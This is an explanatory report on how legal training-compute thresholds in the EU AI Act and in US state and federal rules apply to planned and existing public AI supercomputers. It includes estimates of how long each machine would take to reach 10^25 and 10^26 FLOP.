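# Public AI supercomputers and the legal thresholds for training compute

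## What is a training-compute threshold, and which laws use one?

A training-compute threshold is a legal line based on the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Developers have few or no duties until a model crosses the threshold, after which they must, for example, test it for dangerous abilities, report serious accidents and protect it from theft. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, has the best-known threshold, at 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California and New York have passed laws with a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

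So far, mostly companies have trained models on that scale, but governments are now funding computers in the same class. The EU is backing "AI gigafactories", which are industry-led computing sites with public support, and the US Department of Energy is backing the Solstice system. A model trained on one of these machines could cross the same legal thresholds as a model from OpenAI or Google, but would have different owners, funders and users.

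### Training runs, chips and FLOP

The models that these laws address are collections of adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. A training run sets those numbers. The computer takes a piece of data, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and combines it with the parameters to produce a guess. It measures how wrong the guess was and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. It then repeats these steps with the next piece of data, and a large run continues for weeks or months. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition.

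An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of those multiplications and additions at once, while an ordinary processor does comparatively few. Many AI chips descend from graphics cards, so people call them GPUs (graphics processing units). The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which can in theory do just under 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. A large training run uses thousands of AI chips at the same time, on a network fast enough for them to keep exchanging results.

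Each of these arithmetic steps is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation, such as 6.02 × 10^23. The European Commission's *Article 3* text of the AI Act describes them as integers of fixed precision scaled by an exponent.

The thresholds in force today are set in FLOP, which is a count of operations, rather than FLOP per second, which is a speed. A slow machine can therefore reach 10^25 FLOP too, but it takes longer than a fast one. People often confuse the two units because their common abbreviations differ only in the capitalization of one letter (FLOPs for the count, FLOPS for the speed). The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) uses both spellings for the count within two sentences.

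The size of 10^25 is hard to picture, partly because each step up in the exponent multiplies the number by ten. If all eight billion people alive each did one calculation per second without stopping, they would need about 40 million years to do 10^25 calculations. Reaching 10^26 would take them another 360 million years.

A model's total training compute is typically proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data it is trained on, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. A developer who knows both numbers can work out the total with a short formula. The AI Act counts compute cumulatively, so the total includes more than pre-training, the first big pass over the data. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, also includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower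 material) and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that another model writes). A team that pre-trained a model on one computer and fine-tuned it on another would have to add the compute from both.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

The AI Act singles out models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and a recital describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for those capabilities. Judging capabilities directly is difficult because, according to the same recital, people may understand the full range of what a model can do only once it is on the market, which is too late for a regulator who wants tests done before release.

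Before a large training run starts, a developer has to choose the model's size, gather the data and book the chips, and those choices more or less fix the amount of compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that outside experts wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says one of the measure's main advantages is that a developer can estimate the figure before development and know it before deployment. It adds that the company or centre supplying the chips can potentially verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

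Compute also indicates how much a training run costs. Chips and electricity are expensive, so a high threshold covers the developers with the most money and exempts small firms and university groups. Of all the reasons for using compute, this one applies least well to public machines. A research group with a free allocation on a government computer does not pay for its run, so regulators cannot tell from a large compute total whether the group has lawyers, safety staff or a security team.

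Training compute is also a rough guide to a model's capability. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, that link more training compute to better performance, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Erben and colleagues also report that the link has weakened because more of the gains now come from techniques outside pre-training, such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers. They still judge compute the best measure available before deployment, because the alternatives do worse on the same tests. But they recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny rather than to mark a fixed level of ability, which will take less compute to reach every year.

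### The two European figures

The AI Act's rules for models apply to "general-purpose" models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. That definition includes no compute threshold, but the Commission supplied one in its July 2025 guidelines. Under the guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

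This 10^23 figure is a rough indicator. The guidelines that set it are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. A model below the figure still counts as general-purpose if it turns out to be broadly capable, and a model above it does not count if it can do only a narrow job. The European Commission gives several examples of such narrow models at 10^24 FLOP, including ones that play chess, transcribe speech, or model weather patterns or physical systems. The last example matters for public supercomputers, which have long been used for weather and physics, because it means a centre can put an enormous amount of computation into a climate model without falling under these rules.

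A footnote in the guidelines is more directly relevant to public supercomputers. The Commission had proposed a lower value in its consultation, when its reference list included several models below 10^23 FLOP. It later excluded those models as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover, because non-commercial actors, such as academic groups and research non-profits, had trained them purely for research. Inferring that non-commercial models are out of scope is reasonable while non-commercial groups train small models, but less so once they have access to a gigafactory.

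The second figure, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model becomes a "model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent to one that does. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider (the body that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name) can argue that its model is an exception.

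The drafters called 10^25 an "initial threshold" and expected it to change, but it has not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended much of the AI Act in July 2026, but its list of amendments goes from Article 50 to Article 56, skipping Article 51, which sets the threshold. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 and shows no amendment.

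The other way to change the figure is a delegated act, a piece of secondary law that the Commission can adopt without reopening the Act. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this when technical progress makes it necessary. Early in 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. By April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had made no commitment, although experts and EU governments had urged an update and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. No delegated act appears to have followed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the November meetings of the Act's advisory bodies in some detail and mentioned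 no change to the figure, which is weak evidence that there was none, though a change to such a closely watched number would be hard to miss.

The EU can now enforce the rules that use this figure. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the Act, the maximum is the higher of the two, so a public body with little or no turnover could be fined up to €15 million. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the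 European Commission's answers to common questions about the guidelines.

### The American figure

The US threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which is no longer in force. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply, to require companies developing models above that threshold to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was much lower, at 10^23 operations.

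The order also set a speed threshold for computing clusters. Anyone who possessed a cluster theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second for AI training had to report its location and computing power, whether or not it had trained anything. The AI Act and the state laws have no equivalent. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it with a statute.

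California and New York have kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers broadly capable models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and, like the AI Act, includes later stages such as fine-tuning in the total. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish information about the model on release and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, which include publishing a plan for handling catastrophic risks. SB 53 also provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators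 to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The American texts count "integer or floating-point" operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. The difference is small today but could grow if developers moved more of their training to integer arithmetic. The tenfold gap between the thresholds matters more. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk under the AI Act but falls below California's threshold.

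| Threshold | Legal source | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Guidelines of the European Commission, July 2025 | Indicates a general-purpose AI model, if it generates language, or images or video from text | In use, not binding; Mayer Brown still gave it as current in July 2026 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Presumption of systemic risk | In force and unchanged; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
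| 10^26 operations | California, SB 53 | Developer becomes a "frontier developer" | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| 10^26 operations | New York, RAISE Act | Safety and reporting duties for frontier developers | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| 10^26 operations | US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked 20 January 2025 |

Lawmakers wrote these rules with a single company in mind, one that buys computing power, trains a model and sells it, although the AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities. On a public supercomputer, a government may pay, a computing centre may run the hardware, and a research group may train a model that nobody sells. The laws hardly address which of them has the legal duties, or who checks the work when the developer is the state.

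## Which large public AI computers are planned?

The largest public AI computers now planned are the EU's AI gigafactories, which could number seven, and Solstice, a US machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. None was running in early December 2026. The EU had not yet chosen who would build the gigafactories, and Solstice could be about twice as large as first announced, depending on its chips.

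Announcements usually give a number of chips, but this is a poor guide to size because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Chip counts are therefore commonly converted into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would give the same performance. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that funds public supercomputers and buys time on them, published a conversion table in its *Tender Specifications* (2026) for the gigafactories. A chip in Nvidia's GB200 system counts as 3.44 H100s, and a chip in the newer Vera Rubin system counts as 7.26. A site with 75,000 H100-equivalents could therefore hold as few as 10,300 chips. News reports often overlook this difference. Haeck (2026), in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, gives the larger sites up to 100,000 chips each. That would be right only if the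 sites bought H100s, but the tender requires bidders to use the latest hardware.

The conversion is rough, and EuroHPC JU concedes that any single measure involves technical compromises. For example, it rates Nvidia's B200 at 3.2 H100s, although the B200's peak speed is only about 2.3 times the H100's in a number format common in training. H100-equivalents are good enough for comparing machine sizes, but they overstate how much faster newer chips would finish some training runs.

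### The EU's gigafactories

The legal basis for the gigafactories is *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), which took effect in January. It defines an AI gigafactory as a state-of-the-art, large-scale facility that can handle the whole life of "very large AI models", from development to running them for many users. The facility must also have fast networks, storage, secure access for users, specialist support and sustainable energy and water supplies. The definition does not specify a number of chips or an amount of compute, so it does not refer to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

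The regulation's only indication of how large a gigafactory should be is in a recital, according to which the next generation of frontier models is expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful "AI factories" have now. AI factories are the EU's existing network of AI centres, most of them built around public supercomputers. According to another recital, even the best of them can develop mainly mid-sized models. The EU is therefore backing gigafactories largely so that developers in Europe can train models large enough to be treated as a systemic risk under the AI Act.

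EuroHPC JU used JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, as the baseline for putting numbers on the recital. It estimates JUPITER's capacity at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. Three to four times that is 72,000 to 96,000, and the tender specifies 75,000 for medium-scale sites and 100,000 for large-scale ones.

The call for bids opened on 30 July 2026. It offers places for four medium-scale gigafactories (Lot 1) and three large-scale ones (Lot 2), each built in two phases. A medium-scale site must open with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and later expand to at least 75,000. A large-scale site must open with at least 40,000 and later expand to at least 100,000. If all seven go ahead at the minimum size, together they will have 220,000 H100-equivalents at first and 600,000 after expansion.

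The tender sets no upper limit on the number of chips, and EuroHPC JU will give a large-scale bid more points for every extra chip up to 70,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase and 200,000 in the second. But the EU's contribution does not rise with the size of the site, so a consortium would have to fund the extra chips from other sources.

A gigafactory can also be spread over several sites, even in different countries, as long as fast connections link them. After expansion, at least one site must have 75,000 H100-equivalents. EuroHPC JU gives the example of a project with 75,000 in one country and 50,000 in another, which would qualify as large-scale. For training a single model, the 75,000 is a more useful figure than the total, because chips can exchange results much more easily inside one building than between distant sites.

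The expansion is less certain than the opening phase, mainly because the EU has not yet secured the funding for it. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), a commentary from the European think tank Open Future, puts the EU's firm commitment at €1 billion across all seven projects, with another €4 billion subject to the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Member states must at least match both amounts. EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. In the first phase, a medium-scale project can count on €100 million from the EU and at least as much from national governments, which together is about 4–5% of its cost.

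If the next EU budget does not fund the expansion, some gigafactories could remain at 25,000 or 40,000 H100-equivalents unless private investors pay for the rest. That is one to two times JUPITER's computing capacity, well below the three to four times set out in the regulation. Expansion would also require increasing a medium-scale site's electricity supply from an indicative 15–30 megawatts to at least 120 megawatts, unless the bidder can justify less.

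### When the gigafactories could open

Bids for all seven places were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October, after receiving no bids, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies rarely submit large bids early.

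On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium-scale sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their national budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. This suggests that public money was at least part of the problem. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) kept the December deadline for large-scale sites. It also required bidders to resubmit anything already in the system, including drafts, for technical reasons.

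Bidding for the large-scale sites has closed, but the number of bids was still not public two days later. There should be some competition for the three places. Haeck reported in July that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain were backing plans for large-scale sites. Eighteen member states have joined the procurement, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026).

The winners were due in early 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's July press release, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). That is still possible for the large-scale sites. EuroHPC JU's non-binding June slides, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), allowed about seven weeks for evaluation and award. On that schedule, the large-scale awards would come in late January and the medium-scale ones in late March.

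Each consortium then has up to 18 months from signing its contract to start operating. If contracts are signed about a month after the awards, the gigafactories would have to open by roughly August to October 2028. A consortium that already has a building and a power connection could open sooner. The expansion can take up to 12 more months once the money is available, so most sites are unlikely to reach full size before 2029.

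### Solstice and the other US machines

The US plans fewer machines, but one of them is much larger. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy (DOE), Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle agreed to build two AI supercomputers, Solstice and Equinox, at DOE's Argonne National Laboratory. Solstice would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000, according to the laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. The laboratory expected Equinox in 2026 and gave no date for Solstice.

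EuroHPC JU's table rates the main data-centre models of Blackwell chips at about 3 to 4.5 H100s each. At those rates, Solstice would have roughly 300,000 to 455,000 H100-equivalents, more than all seven gigafactories combined at their opening minimums. Equinox would have 30,000 to 45,000, making it larger than JUPITER and about as large as a gigafactory in its first phase.

Solstice's design has become less clear since then. By May 2026 it was being described as using Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. With 100,000 of those it would have about 726,000 H100-equivalents, more than the seven gigafactories at their minimums even after expansion. But the number of chips could change along with the type. ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, an undated page from the computing centre at Argonne, describes Solstice and Equinox as "still in early stages of development" and gives neither a chip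 type nor a date. The figure of 100,000 Blackwell chips is therefore best read as the announced size, which may not be final.

Both machines belong to the Genesis Mission, DOE's AI programme for science, and are intended partly for training large models. Argonne National Laboratory expects researchers to use them to develop and train new frontier and reasoning models for open science. In the meantime, Oracle has agreed to give DOE access to other Nvidia chips, so a laboratory could start training a large model before either machine is ready.

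Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is getting two machines with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. Lux, an AI system built in partnership with AMD, was due in early 2026. Discovery, due in 2028, will succeed Frontier, Oak Ridge's current flagship, and will run scientific simulations as well as AI. DOE slides from March 2026 include both on a timeline of planned systems, along with Solstice, Equinox and Doudna, a new machine at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The timeline gives no chip counts, so Lux, Discovery and Doudna cannot be compared in size with Solstice.

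### Public machines already running

JUPITER is the largest public machine in the EU. It came fifth in the November 2026 TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The ranking is only a loose guide to AI performance, because it is based on high-precision arithmetic and AI training mostly uses low-precision. EuroHPC JU expects a second machine of JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque in France, in 2027.

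The other large public machines in Europe are smaller. Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano, has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to one H100 in training speed. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 of the same chips and is the UK's largest public AI machine. Japan's ABCI 3.0 is about the same size as Isambard-AI, with 6,128 H200s, which are H100s with more memory. China's machines are harder to assess because its computing centres have largely stopped submitting their best ones to the TOP500.

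Two US machines are bigger than any of these. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has 44,544 AMD chips, each with a peak speed in low-precision arithmetic close to that of an H100. By chip count and peak speed, it already matches the first phase of a large-scale gigafactory. But it mainly does classified work on nuclear weapons, so outside researchers cannot simply apply to train a language model on it. Aurora, at Argonne, has 63,744 Intel chips and is open to scientists, but the software for training large models on Intel's chips is much less established.

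### How public the planned machines are

JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI are public in the ordinary sense that public money paid for them, public institutions run them, and researchers can apply for time on them. The gigafactories and Solstice are only partly public.

A consortium of companies, investors and possibly public bodies will finance, build, own and run each gigafactory. Under the tender, public funders buy computing time in advance, and their share depends on how much they pay. The regulation would also have allowed EuroHPC JU to own part of the hardware. EuroHPC JU calls its role under the tender that of a "strategic anchor customer", a large buyer whose guaranteed payments make it easier to raise private money. The total could reach €10 billion in public funds and €20 billion in private investment.

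The other anchor customers can be hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They may run their part of the site themselves and sell its capacity to their own users, and the tender's rules on European control might not cover the services they sell. Open Future objects that the customers most able to make a gigafactory profitable are the companies whose dominance the project is supposed to reduce. The tender requires bidders to plan for a wider European customer base over time, and the consortium must screen all users, including those who buy capacity through a hyperscaler. Even so, the first very large model from a gigafactory could belong to an American company that rented space there on commercial terms.

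The public funders keep some control through a governance body made up of the European Commission and the countries that pay. Under the Council of the European Union's regulation, the consortium needs this body's approval for major changes of ownership or purpose, and for access by foreign users who might threaten EU interests. The regulation does not require the body's approval for individual training runs, however large.

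The chips will also be mostly American, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get the chips.

Solstice is closer to an ordinary public machine because it will sit at a national laboratory and serve DOE's researchers. But Nvidia and Oracle are partners in the project as well as suppliers. Argonne National Laboratory describes the arrangement as a new model in which government and industry share the investment and the computing power. Its announcement does not specify how they will split the machine's time or who will own the hardware.

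| Machine | Chips | Owner or lead | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale gigafactories, up to 3 (EU) | At least 40,000 H100-equivalents, then 100,000 | Industry consortia | Opening by about autumn 2028 | Bidding closed 3 December 2026; no winners yet; expansion depends on next EU budget |
| Medium-scale gigafactories, up to 4 (EU) | At least 25,000 H100-equivalents, then 75,000 | Industry consortia | Opening by about autumn 2028 | Bids due 4 February 2027; expansion depends on next EU budget |
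| Solstice (US, Argonne) | 100,000 Blackwell chips as announced; possibly Vera Rubin | DOE with Nvidia and Oracle | No firm date | Planned; design unsettled |
| Equinox (US, Argonne) | 10,000 Blackwell chips | DOE with Nvidia and Oracle | Due 2026 | In development, according to ALCF |
| Lux (US, Oak Ridge) | AMD; no count in DOE's timeline | DOE with AMD | Due early 2026 | On DOE's timeline in March 2026 |
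| Discovery (US, Oak Ridge) | AMD; no count in DOE's timeline | DOE | Due 2028 | Planned |
| Alice Recoque (France) | Second EU machine of JUPITER's class | EuroHPC JU | Due 2027 | In preparation |
| Aurora (US, Argonne) | 63,744 Intel chips | DOE | 2025 | Running |
| El Capitan (US, Livermore) | 44,544 AMD chips | DOE | 2025 | Running; mainly classified work |
| JUPITER (Germany) | About 24,000 H100-equivalents | EuroHPC JU | 2025 | Running |
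| Alps (Switzerland) | 10,752 Nvidia GH200s | ETH Zurich | 2024 | Running |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | 6,128 Nvidia H200s | AIST, a national research institute | 2025 | Running |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | University of Bristol, with government funding | 2025 | Running |

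## How long would these machines take to reach 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP?

A project with a whole machine to itself could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days on JUPITER, one to three weeks at a newly opened gigafactory, and roughly a day on Solstice. Reaching 10^26 takes ten times as long, which is from about two months to a year and a half on the public machines now running.

These times assume that the chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed and calculate with 16-bit numbers. Changing either assumption can double or halve the times. Few projects get a whole public machine, so most real runs would take longer.

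### Estimating compute from the hardware

The European Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate a model's training compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, and H is the theoretical peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieve. If a machine has several kinds of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

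An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, it does about 396 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At that speed, a single chip would take about 25 billion seconds to reach 10^25 FLOP, or 7.0 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). A cluster of 25,000 H100s would take 281 hours, or 11.7 days, and a cluster of 100,000 would take 2.9 days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 70 million GPU-hours, or 117 days on the smaller cluster and 29 days on the larger one.

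### Estimating compute from the model

The other method needs no information about the hardware:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or about four more operations per parameter.

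Since the number of parameters is multiplied by the number of training tokens, a small model can use more compute than a larger one if it is trained on enough data. One of the Commission's unnamed examples has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so it used less compute, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

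The same formula gives the amount of data needed to take a model of a given size over a threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters uses 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token in training, so it crosses 10^25 after about 4.2 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 42 trillion. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024. That training run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

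A public project has already come fairly close to 10^25 FLOP. Apertus, an open model that Swiss public institutions trained on Alps and released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its pre-training. Training on another 9 trillion tokens would have taken it past 10^25.

The Commission recommends this formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if P is the number of parameters in use and 6.0 × 10^25 if P is the total. The first figure is correct because unused parameters add no computation.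 Using the total would wrongly place the model far above the EU threshold.

The formula also underestimates the compute needed to train on long passages of text, because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the passage, which grows with the passage's length. The Commission's guidelines treat this work as negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage, a test that practically any modern language model passes. But *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the guidelines cite for the formula, compares passage length with the model's width (how many numbers represent each token), which is far smaller than the parameter count. A model with a width of 16,384, trained on passages of 131,072 tokens, could need up to two-thirds more compute than the formula predicts. Developers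 usually save such long passages for a short final stage of training, so the effect on the total is normally much smaller.

### Times for each machine

The table applies the hardware formula to each public machine, assuming 40% utilisation and the manufacturers' peak speeds for 16-bit numbers. It lists the gigafactories at their minimum sizes, with ranges that run from a site built with H100s to one built with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems.

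| Machine | Chips | Peak speed per chip (10^15 FLOP per second) | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice, with Vera Rubin | 100,000 | 4.0 | 17 hours | 7.2 days |
| Solstice, with Blackwell | 100,000 | 2.5 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| Large-scale gigafactory, expanded | 100,000 H100s or 13,800 Rubins | 0.99 or 4.0 | 2.9–5.3 days | 29–53 days |
| Medium-scale gigafactory, expanded | 75,000 H100s or 10,300 Rubins | 0.99 or 4.0 | 3.9–7.0 days | 39–70 days |
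| Aurora | 63,744 | 0.83 | 5.5 days | 55 days |
| El Capitan | 44,544 | 0.98 | 6.6 days | 66 days |
| Large-scale gigafactory, opening phase | 40,000 H100s or 5,500 Rubins | 0.99 or 4.0 | 7.3–13 days | 73–131 days |
| Equinox | 10,000 | 2.5 | 12 days | 116 days |
| Medium-scale gigafactory, opening phase | 25,000 H100s or 3,400 Rubins | 0.99 or 4.0 | 12–21 days | 117–210 days |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 0.99 | 12 days | 122 days |
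| Alps | 10,752 | 0.99 | 27 days | 272 days |
| ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 | 0.99 | 48 days | 477 days |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 0.99 | 54 days | 537 days |
| Lux, Discovery, Alice Recoque | No count available | – | – | – |

Every machine with a known chip count could therefore reach the EU threshold in less than two months. The American threshold is harder to reach. Isambard-AI would need to run a single job for almost 18 months, by which time the model would probably be out of date. An expanded gigafactory could do it in one to two and a half months, and Solstice in one to two weeks. Japan could soon have a machine with a speed between those two. According to Nvidia, a national project there plans to use 27,500 Rubin chips, which would need 2.6 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 26 days to reach 10^26.

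The gigafactories' times are ranges because H100-equivalents overstate the 16-bit speed of newer chips. EuroHPC JU calculates each chip's score from its speed in seven number formats, adjusted for how fast it can read from memory. The two 16-bit floating-point formats make up 35% of the score, and 8-bit and 4-bit formats make up 60%. Rubin chips are especially fast in the smaller formats, so each counts as 7.26 H100-equivalents despite having only about four times the H100's 16-bit speed. A medium-scale site could meet its opening minimum of 25,000 H100-equivalents with 3,400 Rubin chips, which have the 16-bit speed of about 13,900 H100s. A training run with 16-bit numbers would then take 21 days instead of 12.

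### Utilisation and interruptions

Utilisation is far below 100% because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. Larger clusters tend to have lower utilisation because more chips have to exchange results. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 43% utilisation on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, falling to 38% when it trained on very long passages.

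These figures assume that training runs smoothly. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours in total to train the 405-billion-parameter model, which works out to about 35% of the chips' peak speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 8.1 million GPU-hours rather than 7.0 million, and a cluster of 25,000 H100s takes 13.5 days rather than 11.7.

Public machines may reach even less of their peak speed. The technical report on Apertus (2025) estimates that training would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 of Alps's chips, including overheads. That implies about 20% of peak speed, half the rate assumed in the table. At 20%, JUPITER would need 24 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and eight months to reach 10^26. One research project is weak evidence of what a gigafactory with a permanent engineering team would achieve, but it is a better guide than Meta's results to an academic group's first large run.

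Training time is inversely proportional to utilisation. On 25,000 H100s, 10^25 FLOP takes 18.7 days at 25% utilisation and 9.4 days at 50%, the utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples. On 100,000 H100s, it takes 4.7 and 2.3 days respectively.

EuroHPC JU's tender sets a much higher target of more than 85% chip utilisation during training. That figure almost certainly doesn't belong in the formula, where it would cut the 11.7 days to 5.5. The tender describes the target as the average percentage of chip capacity in use and treats low values as a sign of bottlenecks in data loading or networking. That sounds like the common measure of how much of the time a chip is busy. A chip can be busy nearly all the time and still do less than half the arithmetic it is theoretically capable of.

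Hardware failures also slow large runs. In a typical run, all the chips work in step, so one broken chip can stop thousands of others. Developers limit the lost work by regularly saving a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and restarting from the latest one. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on its 16,384-chip cluster, about one every three hours. Even so, it spent more than 90% of the time on productive training.

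A cluster of 100,000 chips with the same failure rate per chip would stop about every half hour. If each failure wasted as much time as Meta's may have (up to about 18 minutes), the cluster would be productive only about 60% of the time. Solstice would then need 29 hours rather than 17 to reach 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is pessimistic because operators of very large clusters have strong reasons to make restarts faster. It also applies more to Solstice than to the gigafactories, since a large-scale gigafactory would have only about 13,800 Rubin chips even after expansion, fewer chips than Meta used.

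### Advertised speeds and numerical precision

Public announcements suggest Solstice would be far faster than the table shows. In Nvidia's *Powering the Next American Century*, vice president Ian Buck puts the machine at 5,000 exaflops, or 5 × 10^21 operations per second. At that speed and 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 83 minutes.

Buck's figure has no stated number format, but it is exactly 100,000 times the highest speed on Nvidia's specification page for the Rubin chip. That speed is for inference (running a finished model) with 4-bit numbers. It also assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Training runs generally do not use sparsity, so the relevant speeds are the "dense" ones, which do not count skipped operations.

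The number of bits determines how precisely a chip can represent each number. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible values, an 8-bit format has 256, and a 4-bit format has 16. Chips can process the smaller formats much faster, but rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. The choice of format makes a large difference to Solstice's speed:

| Number format (Rubin chips) | Peak speed per chip (10^15 FLOP per second) | Solstice's total (exaflops) | Time to 10^25 FLOP at 40% | Time to 10^26 FLOP at 40% |
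|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse, for inference | 50 | 5,000 | 83 minutes | 14 hours |
| 4-bit, dense, for training | 35 | 3,500 | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| 8-bit, dense | 17.5 | 1,750 | 4 hours | 40 hours |
| 16-bit, dense | 4 | 400 | 17 hours | 7.2 days |

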